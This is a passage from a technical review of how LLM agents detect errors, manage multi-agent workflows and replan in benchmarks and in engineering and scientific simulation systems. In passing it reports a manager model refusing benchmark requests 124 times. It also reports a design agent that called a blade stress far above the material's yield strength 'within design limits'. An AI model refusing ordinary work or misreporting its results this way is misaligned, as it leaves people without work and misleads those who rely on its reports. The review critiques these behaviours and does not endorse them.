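*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of this formula for models that revise their own answers. The general form uses the probability that a correct answer survives revision (here 1 − f) and the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct (here dr). Its predictions closely matched the accuracy of eight models, all now old, over five rounds of revision.

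The formula's weakest assumption is that errors are independent. Half of the 30 wrong simulation models in Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's experiment had the same mistake on the same task, so a run can be nearly certain to fail at one step and safe at the others. The formula also ignores the delay between making an error and finding it. The error in the wing arose in the airfoil search, but the stress simulation exposed it three tasks later, and fixing it meant repeating all four tasks.

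### Why detection is often the limit

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) nearly isolates an agent's ability to notice a failure. Its agents worked on simulated tasks in which a tool failed once and would work if called again. Some failures came with an error message, while in others the tool returned a plausible but wrong value. When the prompt warned of possible failures, the models recovered from 81% of the failures with a message but only about 28% of those without one. The repair was the same in both cases, so most of the difference must come from whether the models noticed the failure. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

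Repair can also be the bottleneck. In *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026), older models without extended reasoning answered maths and science questions, many of them hard for these models, and then revised their answers. When a model changed an answer, the new one was wrong 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the method. In engineering runs, repair often looks easier once the error has been located. Taverniers and colleagues planted three defects that stopped their simulator, and a single local edit fixed each one.

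Checks differ in which errors they can detect. The weakest check is whether the program runs, and all 30 of the wrong production models built and ran normally. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira applied eight checks of the models' behaviour, including whether items disappeared and whether workers were busy while their stations stood idle. These checks flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models, but 15 of those shared one mistake and the other was flagged by chance. They also wrongly flagged 21 of the 207 valid models. With r = 0.9, acting on every flag would repair about 14 models, so it would increase the number of valid models only if it spoiled fewer than 14 of the 21 that were wrongly flagged.

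An agent's own tests can miss errors in its work. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 runs in which agents checked their own finite element code and submitted it with errors. In 73.1% of these runs the tests covered too few cases, in 70.3% they relied on checks too general to confirm the numbers, and in 28.5% they contained the same error as the code. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models miss errors in their own output that they flag when the same errors appear in text from elsewhere.

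A separate tester can help with both problems. In an exploratory setup, Hamdi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write the code and Claude Fable 5.1 test it without seeing the source. The estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with at most 78.8% for agents working alone. But those agents used other models, so the separate tester may not explain the whole difference. When the two models swapped roles, one program matched a known solution almost perfectly but failed when the tester tried other loads and meshes. One test moved the whole boundary by the same amount, which should have moved every interior point equally, but a wrong derivative put one point in the wrong place.

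Mass or charge must balance in any correct calculation, so an agent can check for conservation without knowing the answer. But a calculation can pass this check and still not be the one the client wanted. Taverniers and colleagues requested an injection of 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days. Some generated inputs set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and never stopped the injection. The balance check passed because the stored mass matched the injected mass, but comparing the input with the request exposed the error.

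That comparison doesn't help if the request itself is wrong. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) planted four errors in the instructions for a physics model. The agent resolved two unaided and one after a hint, but never found the fourth, a missing correction for diffusion through porous material. Despite this error, charge balanced to about two parts in 100 billion. The model also matched the experimental data, because the fitting step had compensated by making another parameter 41% too low.

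An independent solver can expose such an error if it does not share the faulty instructions. Castro and colleagues found silent errors in their own instructions with the help of a separate model in COMSOL, a commercial simulation program. Comparing several agents that used the same instructions would have been a much poorer check. The agents' results agreed to within 0.04% after the instructions were corrected, but they could have agreed just as closely on a shared mistake. Outside references can also be wrong. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira compared agent-built models of a welding workshop with a published model by human experts, and the disagreement led them to an error in the experts' model.

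## How well agents manage workflows in tests

In October 2025, Masters and colleagues released Manager Agent Gym, the simulator built on their model of the manager's problem. It has 20 workflows, including a marketing campaign, an airline launch and a contract negotiation. Each comes with a task graph, a team of AI workers and simulated humans, and a simulated client. Workers can join or leave during a run, and the client's priorities can change, for example from speed to quality to compliance.

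### Managing step by step or assigning everything at the start

Masters and colleagues compared three managers, all based on GPT-5. The random manager had to take a randomly chosen type of action at each turn. The step-by-step manager reasoned about the task graph before every action and could inspect the work, change the graph or delegate. The up-front manager assigned each task to the most suitable worker at the start and then left the team alone. Each manager ran each workflow five times, with at most 100 actions per run.

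Goal completion is the share of points earned for 10 to 25 deliverables, most of which a language model judged. The constraint score falls with each soft constraint the run breaks and drops to zero if the run breaks a hard one.

| Manager | Goal completion | Constraint adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Step-by-step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Up-front | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The step-by-step manager, the only one that planned dynamically, met fewer goals mainly because it was slow. Its runs took 46.9 simulated hours on average, and it spent much of that time waiting for simulated humans to finish tasks that other tasks depended on. The up-front manager sent out tasks in bulk, which shortened 16 of the 20 workflows, including the marketing campaign, which took 82.9 fewer hours. The step-by-step manager completed about 80% of the tasks in its graphs but earned less than a third of the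 goal points. A manager that splits a task into five parts and finishes four of them may still leave the client without the deliverable.

Constraints often depend on the order of the work, such as getting a sign-off before a contract goes out. The step-by-step manager could work out this order as it went, while the up-front manager assigned tasks in bulk and skipped most of that reasoning. In workflows heavy on documentation and auditing, the step-by-step manager scored 0.579 on constraints and the up-front manager 0.419. In workflows that mostly required action, such as the airline launch, the up-front manager scored 0.373 higher on goals.

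The random manager scored 0.432 on constraints while completing almost nothing, so the advantage on this measure is less impressive than it looks. Much of the score seems to come from not breaking rules, which is easy for a team that does little. The comparison also combines two differences, because the up-front manager both ran more work in parallel and never revised its plan. A manager that assigned everything at the start and stepped in only when something failed might have done well on both measures, but Masters and colleagues did not test one.

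The researchers repeated the step-by-step runs with the older GPT-4.1. About 19% of GPT-5's actions split tasks, refined them or added dependencies, compared with under 2% of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 sent more than twice as many messages, checked the status of tasks more often and was more likely to do nothing. GPT-5 completed more goals, reaching 0.6 to 0.7 on its best workflows, but the two models were about equal on constraints and on meeting the client's preferences. GPT-5 still met fewer goals working step by step than it did by assigning every task at once. Some of its planning may have slowed the work, since tasks can get stuck at each added dependency.

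### When dividing the work helps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied the structure of the team instead of the manager's decisions. They compared a single agent with four team designs:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and a program joins their results without comparing them.
- Centralized: an orchestrating agent divides the work and checks the results.
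- Decentralized: the agents debate until they agree.
- Hybrid: an orchestrating agent directs the team, and the workers can also talk to each other.

The study covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest. All the designs had the same tools, instructions and computation limit. The researchers chose the design before each run and no person took part, so the results show when dividing work among agents helps, but not whether a human or an agent should control the workflow.

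On a financial analysis benchmark, the average score rose 80.8%, from 0.349 with one agent to 0.631 with centralized coordination. The work divides naturally among agents, since one can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings.

On PlanCraft, which involves making objects in the game Minecraft, every team design did worse than a single agent. The single agent scored 0.568, the hybrid team 0.346 (39% lower) and the independent team 0.170 (70% lower). In one example, a single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the object. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although all of them could already see the inventory. The team used part of its limited budget on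 discussion that the task barely needed. By the same logic, a team is likely to suit the forty entries in the bridge report but not the redesign of the wing, where each step needs the previous result.

Kim and colleagues estimate error amplification, the extra work caused by coordination failures, from the text agents produced during a run. They give independent teams a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams 4.4, with a single agent at 1. These factors don't measure how often teams gave wrong answers. Across all the benchmarks, single agents failed 53.4% of the time, centralized teams 53.7% and independent teams 63.0%, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate. Checking by an orchestrator does seem to contain errors, but it affects final results far less than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

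Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict how well a system will do. It explains about 37% of the variation in scores for combinations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version that uses only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full model is more useful for choosing between designs, and picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases. It is much less reliable at predicting scores on a new kind of task.

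The researchers consider it especially robust that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, but the statistical support is weaker than they suggest. When they allowed for having only six benchmarks, the term that measures whether extra agents help less on tasks a single agent finds easy was no longer significant. Single-agent success remained a significant predictor, but this mostly means that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. On the two coding and command-line benchmarks, the rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, so it may still be a reasonable rule of thumb.

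### Fixing software bugs

In 2024, a fixed workflow called Agentless beat agents with more freedom at fixing software bugs. It handled every bug in the same three steps: find the faulty code, write several possible repairs, and test them to choose one. Models at that time easily made mistakes when they had to choose each action themselves, and the fixed sequence left them fewer choices to get wrong.

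Agents that choose their own steps have since become much better. Kim and colleagues tested eight models as single agents on 20 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark for repairing software. The agents could use a command line, edit files and run tests in any order, and they resolved 52.2% of the issues on average. Teams of agents scored 2% to 15% lower. The study did not test a fixed pipeline with the same models, so it can't show whether letting agents choose their steps is now an advantage or whether better models would improve both approaches. The samples are also small, so the margin of error for any one model and design is around 20 percentage points.

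More recent tests also involve larger jobs. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (October 2026), a lead agent decides how many workers to start and what each should do. In one benchmark, agents rebuild 16 Python libraries from a code skeleton and a set of tests. Workers see only their own subtasks and can't exchange messages with anyone while running, so the lead has to include everything they need in the assignment. The models are from the GPT-5.6 family, a later generation than those in Kim and colleagues' study.

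### Managing a team in 2026

Manager Agent Gym supplies both the task graph and the workers. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, June 2026) tests a harder version of the job, in which the manager has to create its own team. The benchmark has 258 rounds across 41 scenarios from law, medicine, engineering, business and science. In each round, the manager receives a request and has to produce a result that a program can check. New or corrected files arrive before 44 rounds and change the answers to later requests.

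The manager can read only text, so it has to create workers to examine images, audio and video. It decides each worker's task and which files and tools that worker may use. It can also write a script to coordinate them, as in Claude Code. All twelve managers used the same small models as workers, so differences in the scores should mostly reflect the managers.

Claude Fable 5 completed 74.4% of the rounds, Gemini 3.5 Flash 69.8% and GPT-5.5 63.6%. But managers almost never got every round of a scenario right. A scenario has about six rounds, so Fable 5 would have completed around 16% of the scenarios without an error if its failures had been spread at random, but the actual figure was near zero. The benchmark's design probably explains much of the difference, since every scenario contains deliberate traps, such as an inaccurate transcript next to the original recording. The result is therefore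 a poor estimate of how often ordinary projects would fail, but it shows that managers that handle most requests correctly still make mistakes over a longer job.

One common mistake was leaving old information in place after an update. In a scenario about a product launch, the manager acknowledged a correction in conversation but never went back to make the change in the document it was preparing.

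Managers also gave their workers too much access. Even with the best manager, workers used less than half of the files they were allowed to open. The extra access did not improve results, and it increases the damage a faulty worker could do.

Writing more scripts did not make a manager more successful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the scripting tool 103 times and completed 61.6% of the rounds, while GPT-5.4 used it 13 times and completed 63.2%. Xiong and colleagues ran each model through the benchmark only once, so a difference this small could be due to chance. Fable 5's score includes some help from Claude Opus 4.8, which stepped in 124 times when Fable 5 refused a request.

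### Passing results between agents

A manager can assign every task sensibly and still fail to pass along a result that another worker needs. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, July 2026) tests this separately. The planner receives a finished task graph, decides which agent does each task and lists which results must pass from one agent to another. A simulator then calculates, without running any agents, how well the plan would work. For example, if the agent that summarises the bridge report never receives one of the chapters, the simulator halves that chapter's value and lowers the summary's quality.

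With 10 tasks, all nine models missed fewer than one handoff per plan on average. With 100 tasks, the averages ranged from 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22.7 for the weakest model, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.75 and GPT-5.5 at 6.3. Ren and colleagues tested three of the models on larger graphs. Opus 4.8 included 98% of the necessary handoffs with 500 tasks but only 44% with 1,000, while Gemini still included all of them. Some current models can therefore handle large graphs, but a planner that is reliable at one size may fail badly at twice that size.

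When Ren and colleagues raised the limit from 16 agents to 64, the planners used more than twice as many agents, but their scores hardly changed. A team was most useful when the work did not fit into one agent's context, the amount of text it can handle at once. Using a team raised the quality score from 0.423 to 0.725 when each agent was limited to 16,000 tokens, but only from 0.852 to 0.859 when the limit was 128,000.

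The simulator's scores had a correlation of 0.816 with the quality of real runs in Claude Code, but this is based on only six models, and leaving out one of them lowers the correlation to 0.42. The simulator is therefore better evidence of where plans lose information than of which model makes the best manager. It also tests only the initial plan, not replanning.

### Replanning after something goes wrong

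Zhu and colleagues' work on silent tool failures showed how hard it is for agents to notice errors. They also measured how failures affect the whole task, running each of their benchmark's 400 tasks without a failure and with each of four kinds of failure. The last two columns show success rates averaged over the four kinds.

| Model | No failure | Failure, standard prompt | Failure, prompt warns of failures |
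|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 31% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 22% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 26% | 46% |

Adding a warning about tool failures to the prompt helped all three models, so part of the problem is that they don't account for such failures by default. That part is easy to fix, but even with the warning, their success rates stayed far below normal.

When a tool reported its error, the average recovery rate was 81% if the agent could just retry, but 38% if the tool stayed broken and the agent had to find another route or recognise that none existed. The error message made the failure easy to notice in both cases, so this is good evidence that replanning is difficult in itself.

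Larger models were not much better at recovering from failures. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate about 18 percentage points higher on tasks without failures, but a recovery rate only 5 points higher. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, and they differed in more than size.

The length of the detour also matters. In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents 327 retail tasks that took about 25 turns on average. The agents had to search a library of 1,665 tools for the ones they needed. The researchers blocked some useful tools but always left at least one way to solve the task. For example, a tool for checking a refund might return an error, report the refund's status as "tuna", or be replaced by a tool that checks the order instead.

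GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks when nothing was blocked, about 30% when only one workable route was left, and 11.4% when that route was the longest of the possible routes. The tasks were still solvable, so the drop reflects the agent's difficulty in finding and completing another route. The drop doesn't measure replanning alone, though, because a longer route also gives the agent more chances to make an ordinary mistake.

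Sometimes the tools work but the situation changes. In *STT-Arena* (2026), ticket prices may change while an agent is booking a trip, so the flight it chose is no longer the best one. GLM-5.1, a large open model that completed 76% of Zhu and colleagues' tasks when no tool failed, scored only about 27% on this test. A 4-billion-parameter model, very small by current standards, matched that score after training on this kind of task. This suggests developers can train for replanning directly instead of waiting for larger models, although 27% is still low.

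*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) compares three ways to fix a travel itinerary after a disruption. One replans the whole trip using a language model and Z3, a program that searches for solutions to a set of constraints. With Gemini as the language model, this method had the highest success rate when several disruptions happened at once. After a single disruption, a planner that repaired the existing itinerary did about as well and kept more of the original. Replanning the whole trip is therefore most useful when a lot has changed, but after a small problem it may cancel bookings needlessly.

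### What has not been retested

The 2026 results are hard to compare with those from Manager Agent Gym because the tasks and scores are different, so Fable 5's 74.4% and GPT-5's 0.313 don't show how much managers have improved. The manager's job has clearly changed, since managers now create their own workers and write the scripts that coordinate them. The most important comparison for dynamic planning is between revising a plan during the run and assigning everything at the start, and it does not seem to have been repeated in Manager Agent Gym with a newer model. A current model might waste less time on managing, but up-front assignment could have improved as well.

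Kim and colleagues checked their predictions on newer models only for web research, where the predictions for team designs were off by about 6 percentage points on average. It is uncertain whether teams of current models would still do so much worse than a single agent on sequential tasks like those in PlanCraft.

The replanning benchmarks from May and June 2026 also came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so they probably understate how often the best current models succeed. Their runs are also short compared with actual work. Zhu and colleagues allowed 25 steps and Liu and colleagues allowed 100 turns, while the port of Bun took eleven days, with a person doing much of the replanning. A controlled test would have to run similarly long projects with and without a person helping to replan.

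## Who directs the work in engineering and scientific agent systems

Papers on engineering and scientific agents tend to call a system autonomous if it gets from a request to a result without human help. Both a fixed workflow and a planning agent can operate end to end in this way, so the label doesn't establish who directs the work. That depends on who wrote the order of the steps, who may change it, who judges the result, and what the system does when a step fails.

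### Who wrote the order of the steps

Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *AutoMOOSE*, automate simulations in MOOSE, a program for problems that combine several kinds of physics. Their main example is grain growth. Copper consists of many small crystals, or grains, and in hot copper the larger grains grow at the expense of the smaller ones. One prompt asked for simulations at 300, 450, 600 and 750 kelvin. About 380 minutes later, the system delivered fitted growth rates with no further input. Nearly all of that was computing time, because the 750-kelvin simulation alone ran for 22,820 seconds on a laptop. (Elsewhere in the paper, Manna and colleagues put the study at under two hours, which must refer to a faster machine or be a mistake.)

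Six agents work in an order that never changes. The Architect turns the prompt into settings, the Input Writer produces a file that MOOSE can read, and the Runner starts the simulation. The Reviewer checks that it finished, the Visualization agent fits the growth curves, and the Skeptic tests the result against physical laws. Manna and colleagues write the pipeline as

S = f₆ ∘ f₅ ∘ f₄ ∘ f₃ ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁(U)

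where U is the user's request, f₁ is the Architect, and each later agent works on the output of the one before. The Architect can decide how many temperatures to simulate, but no agent can add a step or choose which one comes next. "Autonomous" here means that nobody intervened in a fixed sequence. A user who wants to intervene can override the settings before launch.

Much of AutoMOOSE is also ordinary code. The researchers wrote a plugin that generates the input file and always returns the same file for the same settings. On eight core tasks, it always produced eight valid files, while Claude Opus 4.8 on its own produced between three and seven. Manna and colleagues credit the structure around the model for the difference. That seems right, but they compared a model that had a tested program with one that didn't, so the result is better evidence for writing known steps into code than for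 dividing work among agents.

In *Engineering.ai*, a Chief Engineer agent leads specialist agents for aerodynamics, acoustics, structures and optimisation, all running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper describes the Chief Engineer as planning the project and delegating the tasks, but the published algorithm leaves it fewer decisions than this suggests. The algorithm lists six phases in a set order: experimental design, aerodynamic analysis, acoustic analysis, choice of airfoil, structural analysis and optimisation. It also specifies the formula for choosing the airfoil, which gives aerodynamic efficiency a weight of 60% and quietness 40%.

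The Chief Engineer agent holds some of the process logic because it decides what to simulate, which is part of splitting the goal. For a small drone wing, it picked four airfoils and drew up twelve combinations of airfoil, speed and angle of attack. But the six phases don't allow for the repair in the earlier drone example, where a failed stress test led to a new airfoil search. The developers acknowledge that their explicit control flow makes the system less adaptable in unforeseen situations and say they chose it for reproducibility.

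In *TurboAgent* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that designs compressor blades, a planning agent based on DeepSeek V3.2 decides which other agents to use for each request and in what order. Those agents generate blade shapes, predict their performance within milliseconds, optimise them, and run slower simulations of airflow and strength.

The published test of the planner consists of three requests. The first asked for three designs and a quick performance check. The second asked for a quick check and, if the result was satisfactory, full simulations. The third asked for a quick check and, if the design missed its targets, optimisation. The planner laid out a suitable sequence each time, including the conditional branches, but three examples are too few to estimate a success rate. The requests also already contained the steps and any conditions, so the planner only had to translate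 them into a workflow the software could run. A harder test would give it the performance targets and leave it to work out that a failed check calls for optimisation.

The complete design run has a similar weakness. Du and colleagues write that it "operates without explicit human intervention", but the conversation they print contains three user prompts. The first asks for ten designs, optimisation if necessary, and simulations of all ten. The second tells the system to select the best four. The third asks for performance maps of those four, sets three criteria for comparing them, and requests a final recommendation. The user therefore decided when to cut the ten designs to four, which further analysis to run and how to choose the final design. The agents carried out the steps between these decisions on their own, but the user managed the run as a whole.

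HEPTAPOD makes this division of control a setting. Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *HEPTAPOD*, connect a language model to the programs that particle physicists use to simulate collisions, and offer three ways of working with the same tools:

- In to-do mode, the user writes the list of tasks and the agent carries them out in order.
- In planner mode, the user states a goal, and the agent inspects the files, writes a plan and executes it.
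- In explorer mode, there is no overall plan, and the agent responds to one instruction at a time.

To-do mode is close to a fixed workflow, while in explorer mode the user manages the work. The agent decides the order of the steps only in planner mode. All three modes use the same tools, so a reader cannot determine who directed a particular run from a description of what the agent can do.

The published example of planner mode is a search for the signature of a leptoquark, a hypothetical particle that would link the two basic families of matter, at three possible masses. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, had to convert a physics model into a usable format, simulate the collisions, follow the debris, group it into jets and reconstruct the particle's mass. The agent was allowed to plan freely, but it had few choices to make because valid configuration files for the main programs already existed.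 The physics also largely determined the order of the steps, since a collision has to be simulated before its debris can be followed.

### Who judges a finished simulation

A simulation can run normally and still be wrong, so the success rates of these systems depend on what their developers counted as success.

*Engineering.ai* completed all 432 of its structural simulations without a failed mesh, a solver problem or manual help, and the developers conclude that the system is trustworthy. This is good evidence that the software runs reliably on variations of one wing, but it does not cover the choices that led to that wing, some of which look doubtful. The twelve airflow simulations never compared two airfoils at the same speed and angle. At 25 metres per second, for example, the Chief Engineer tested NACA 4412, the airfoil eventually selected, at 5° and the other three at 0°, 1° and 2°.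 Lift rises with the angle, so part of NACA 4412's advantage in lift came from the test conditions. The plan also lists a Reynolds number of 291,000, but a wing with a 10-centimetre chord at that speed would have one of about 170,000 in air at sea level.

The user had asked the system to focus on minimising noise, but all four airfoils came out at 135.8 decibels at 25 metres per second, at every angle tested, and they tied again at both higher speeds. *Engineering.ai* presents this as a finding that noise depends on speed and not on shape. Speed may well dominate, but the noise model takes the thickness of the air layer next to the wing as an input, and that thickness varies with shape and angle. A tie to a tenth of a decibel could mean that the airflow results never reached the noise calculation. The workflow had no step for checking this, and it dropped noise as a criterion and chose the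 airfoil on aerodynamic performance alone.

The system reports that its final optimisation found a design with 18% less stress than the best one it had simulated, 224 megapascals instead of 274. But the 224 is a statistical prediction with an uncertainty of 51 megapascals, about as large as the improvement. The paper gives only this predicted stress, although the published algorithm includes a last simulation to check the chosen design.

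TurboAgent's results for airflow are more convincing because they come from a simulation program separate from the model that generated the blades. Its design agent generated 130 blades for targets it had not seen in training, and 124 of the airflow simulations converged. In those 124, the simulated performance followed the targets closely, with R² values of 0.98 for mass flow and pressure ratio and 0.92 for efficiency.

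The four finalists in the complete design run had maximum stresses between 3.95 and 15.3 gigapascals. Ti-6Al-4V, a titanium alloy common in compressor blades, has a yield strength of roughly 0.9 gigapascals, above which it deforms permanently. The blade that the system recommended had a stress of 10.6 gigapascals, nearly twelve times that limit. Either all four blades would fail or, more likely, the strength calculation contains an error in units or scale. The agent's own comparison table listed a stress below the material's yield strength as the target, but the agent still described the recommended blade's stress as "within design limits for advanced compressor alloys". A one-line check of each stress against the yield strength would have rejected all four designs, and an engineer who knew compressors would probably have questioned the calculation.

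AutoMOOSE has a stage called the Skeptic, which applies tests chosen by the researchers. In grain growth simulations, the number of grains should start at the number requested and never rise, and the growth curve should fit a known law with an R² of at least 0.90. In simulations of an iron-chromium alloy that separates into two phases, the total amount of chromium must stay constant. It drifted by about 6 parts per million in the published run, within the limit of 10.

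Manna and colleagues tested the pipeline on 25 grain-growth tasks without human intervention. It wrote a readable input file for all 25. Nineteen simulations finished and showed grain growth, and 15 of those also passed the Skeptic. The paper traces the failures to two defects in the input generator, but these account for only six of the ten. In four tasks, the generator used placeholder values instead of the properties of copper, and in two three-dimensional tasks it used time steps suited to two dimensions. The other four simulations finished but fell slightly short of an R² of 0.90.

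The benchmark is weaker support for the Skeptic than it seems. Six of the ten rejected simulations never finished, so a simple completion check would have caught them, and Manna and colleagues believe that grains grew correctly in the other four. Testing whether the Skeptic catches wrong physics would require planting errors in a simulation that don't stop it from running.

The threshold can also reject sound work. In the four-temperature study, the 450-kelvin simulation had an R² of 0.749. A human expert's version of the same problem scored 0.750 and would also have failed. Both started with only 15 grains, too few for the growth law to show clearly. The small number also distorted the main result, the activation energy, which measures how strongly growth speeds up with temperature. It came out at 0.296 electronvolts, although the user had entered 0.23. After 1,000 simulations with different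 numbers of grains, the estimate for a large sample was 0.228. A person or a capable planner might have looked at the first result and asked for more grains, but AutoMOOSE's recovery rules include no such step.

### What happens when a step fails

AutoMOOSE and *Engineering.ai* both recover from failures by following rules written in advance. If AutoMOOSE's solver diverges, a recovery program halves the first time step and runs the simulation again. It can also refine the mesh or extend the simulated time, and after three attempts it reports the problem to the user. *Engineering.ai* sorts failures by their error messages. For example, it makes a failed mesh 20% coarser or has a diverging solver take smaller steps. It also stops after three retries. It saves its progress regularly so that it does not have to start over after a failure late in a run.

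These are conditional branches within a fixed workflow. They handle familiar numerical problems well, but neither system can reconsider the plan after a failure. Manna and colleagues report tests of the recovery program's parts and do not claim that it rescued any of the 25 tasks. They themselves fixed the two defects in the generator after the benchmark.

TurboAgent's planner is supposed to replan as results come in. The published runs do not show it repairing a failed simulation, and Du and colleagues' analysis excludes the six simulations that failed to converge.

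HEPTAPOD gives the model the most freedom. When one of the physics programs fails, ordinary code turns its output into a short error message that identifies the problem. The model then decides what to do next, such as correcting a setting, trying another tool or asking the user. The user can also require approval for individual tool calls. A physicist can review more in a configuration file than in a single call, because each file sets out a whole stage of the simulation before that stage begins.

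### Agent-MD: rules in charge, with a model in reserve

*Agent-MD* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) describes a different arrangement. The team studied montmorillonite, a clay that swells when wet and that engineers use in barriers around nuclear waste. Their simulations follow the clay's molecules as the air dries from 90% relative humidity to 30% and then 10%. Each later stage starts from the accepted final state of the one before, so a mistake at 90% would carry through to the end.

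The researchers set the scientific question, the humidities and the quantities to measure. A language model then proposed which clays to compare, the order of the simulations, and rules for running and accepting them. It suggested five clays: three with the same electric charge in their layers but different metal ions (sodium, potassium and calcium), and two more sodium clays, one with a lower charge and one with a higher charge. A researcher reviewed and approved the proposal, which then became a specification that software could follow. From then on, an ordinary rule-based program ran the simulation campaign.

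Five clays at three humidities make 15 states. For each, the program runs a stretch of simulation, analyses it and applies the approved rules. The main test is whether the amount of water has settled. Over the last million time steps, the standard deviation must be below 3% of the mean for the total water, 5% for the water between the clay layers and 8% for the water on the outer surfaces. The program also looks for trends and checks the temperature, the number of ions and whether the simulation started from the right file. If the water has not settled, the program continues the simulation. If it has, the program archives the result and moves on to the next humidity. If the rules do not give a safe answer, it pauses and requests a review.

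The campaign took 120 cycles of simulation and analysis. The potassium clay needed 24 cycles and 42 million steps to settle at 90% humidity, but only one cycle and 2 million steps at 10%. A fixed simulation length would have stopped some runs too early or wasted much computing on others. No language model was involved in these decisions. The workflow adapted a lot to its results, but only through branches a researcher had approved in advance.

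One state, the potassium clay at 30% humidity, reached review because the program had stopped it for exceeding the limit on steps per state. The program had counted 60.1 million steps, but 42.1 million of those came from the previous humidity, and the current state had run for only 18 million. This was an error in the stopping rule, and the simulation itself was sound. Wang and colleagues corrected the count, resumed from the last saved file without losing any work, and accepted the state after another 6 million steps.

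The workflow did not call the model even for this review. If it had, the model could have diagnosed the problem but not fixed it. The model can only recommend an action from a short list, such as retrying, stopping or waiting for a person, and the only setting it may change is the length of the next stretch of simulation. Other code checks each recommendation before it takes effect. If the model is unavailable or returns an invalid answer, the case goes to a person. These limits protect the campaign from bad suggestions, but a person has to repair any fault in the rules.

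Wang and colleagues later tested the model, GPT-5.5, on a record of this incident without showing it the solution. They also gave it a case from development, in which an old test had left a complete and plausible result file that did not belong to the campaign. The model identified both problems and recommended suitable responses. This is only a demonstration, because two cases with one attempt each are too few to estimate how often the model would be right.

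The study did not compare this design with one where a model makes every decision, or with one where only people review problems. Wang and colleagues expect constant use of a model to cost more, take longer and make the run less predictable, but they did not measure cost, response time or the quality of repairs. The campaign made no model calls during production, which shows that it could do without them at that stage, but the model had a part in planning and may have helped write the software.

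The more serious gap is that errors could escape review. The program requests help only when its rules detect a problem, and all 15 states count as successes because they passed those same rules. A clay that had stalled far from its true final state could pass because it looked settled. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules do not prove equilibrium, and they ran each clay only once, so they could not compare independent runs.

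Other scientific agents let the model decide more. Wang and colleagues mention MDCrow, an agent for molecular simulations that reasons about which tool to use at each step. Menzo and colleagues describe LLM4HEP, in which agents work alongside the workflow manager Snakemake to write, run and correct the analysis code for a measurement of the Higgs boson. More freedom is most useful when nobody can write the rules in advance, for instance because the analysis depends on what the data contain. In the clay study, the same decision came up 120 times, and a model that made it afresh each time might have been inconsistent.

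### How cost and record-keeping affect who should decide

Waiting for a manager adds relatively little time when the computation takes hours. An hour's review would lengthen AutoMOOSE's 380-minute study by about 16%. A review before launch can also save computing time. In the AutoMOOSE benchmark, the four tasks with placeholder values each had their own supercomputer node, although anyone comparing the input file with the properties of copper could have seen the mistake beforehand. Approval is therefore best placed just before a step that needs a lot of computing time.

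Computing time also influences the order of the steps. TurboAgent predicts a blade's performance in milliseconds before it starts an airflow simulation, which takes about half an hour on 30 processor cores. An agent can rearrange the quick checks with little risk, but if it skips them or repeats the simulation without good reason, it can use up the computing budget before anyone notices.

Mistakes with physical samples can be harder to undo. Wang and colleagues could return to a saved file after their program stopped too early, but a laboratory cannot restore a specimen that an agent has overheated. If only one specimen exists, a person should approve the heating schedule even when the agent's plans are usually good. The agent could still handle the measurements afterwards without approval, since it can repeat an analysis as often as necessary.

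Other researchers must also be able to repeat the work. They can do this even if a model wrote the plan, provided that the system saves what it ran. Reproducibility therefore doesn't require a fixed workflow, although *Engineering.ai* gives it as the reason for choosing one. AutoMOOSE stores the input file, random seed, program location and number of processors for every simulation, so one command can repeat it without any agent. HEPTAPOD's configuration files serve the same purpose. Asking the model to plan again would be much less reliable, as the varying results from Claude Opus 4.8 suggest.

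An agent that replans needs a fuller record that includes each version of the plan and the result that led to each change. Without it, a reader can repeat the final simulation but cannot tell whether the agent ran twenty others and kept only this one. Code that the agent writes during the run adds to what researchers must check. Menzo and colleagues point out that researchers can validate a standard tool once and then rely on it, but have to check newly generated code every time. The group uses standard tools for recurring operations and leaves one-off tasks, such as an unusual plot, to the model. The same division would suit process logic, with tested code for recurring decisions and a planner for those that nobody could have specified in advance.

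| System | Who wrote the order of steps | Who may change it | Who judges the result | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMOOSE | the researchers, for every request | the researchers, between runs | the Skeptic, with tests the researchers chose | up to three preset corrections, then a report to the user |
| Engineering.ai | the developers set six phases, and the Chief Engineer agent picks the simulations | the developers, between runs | a preset formula and the agents | up to three preset corrections, with a return to saved progress |
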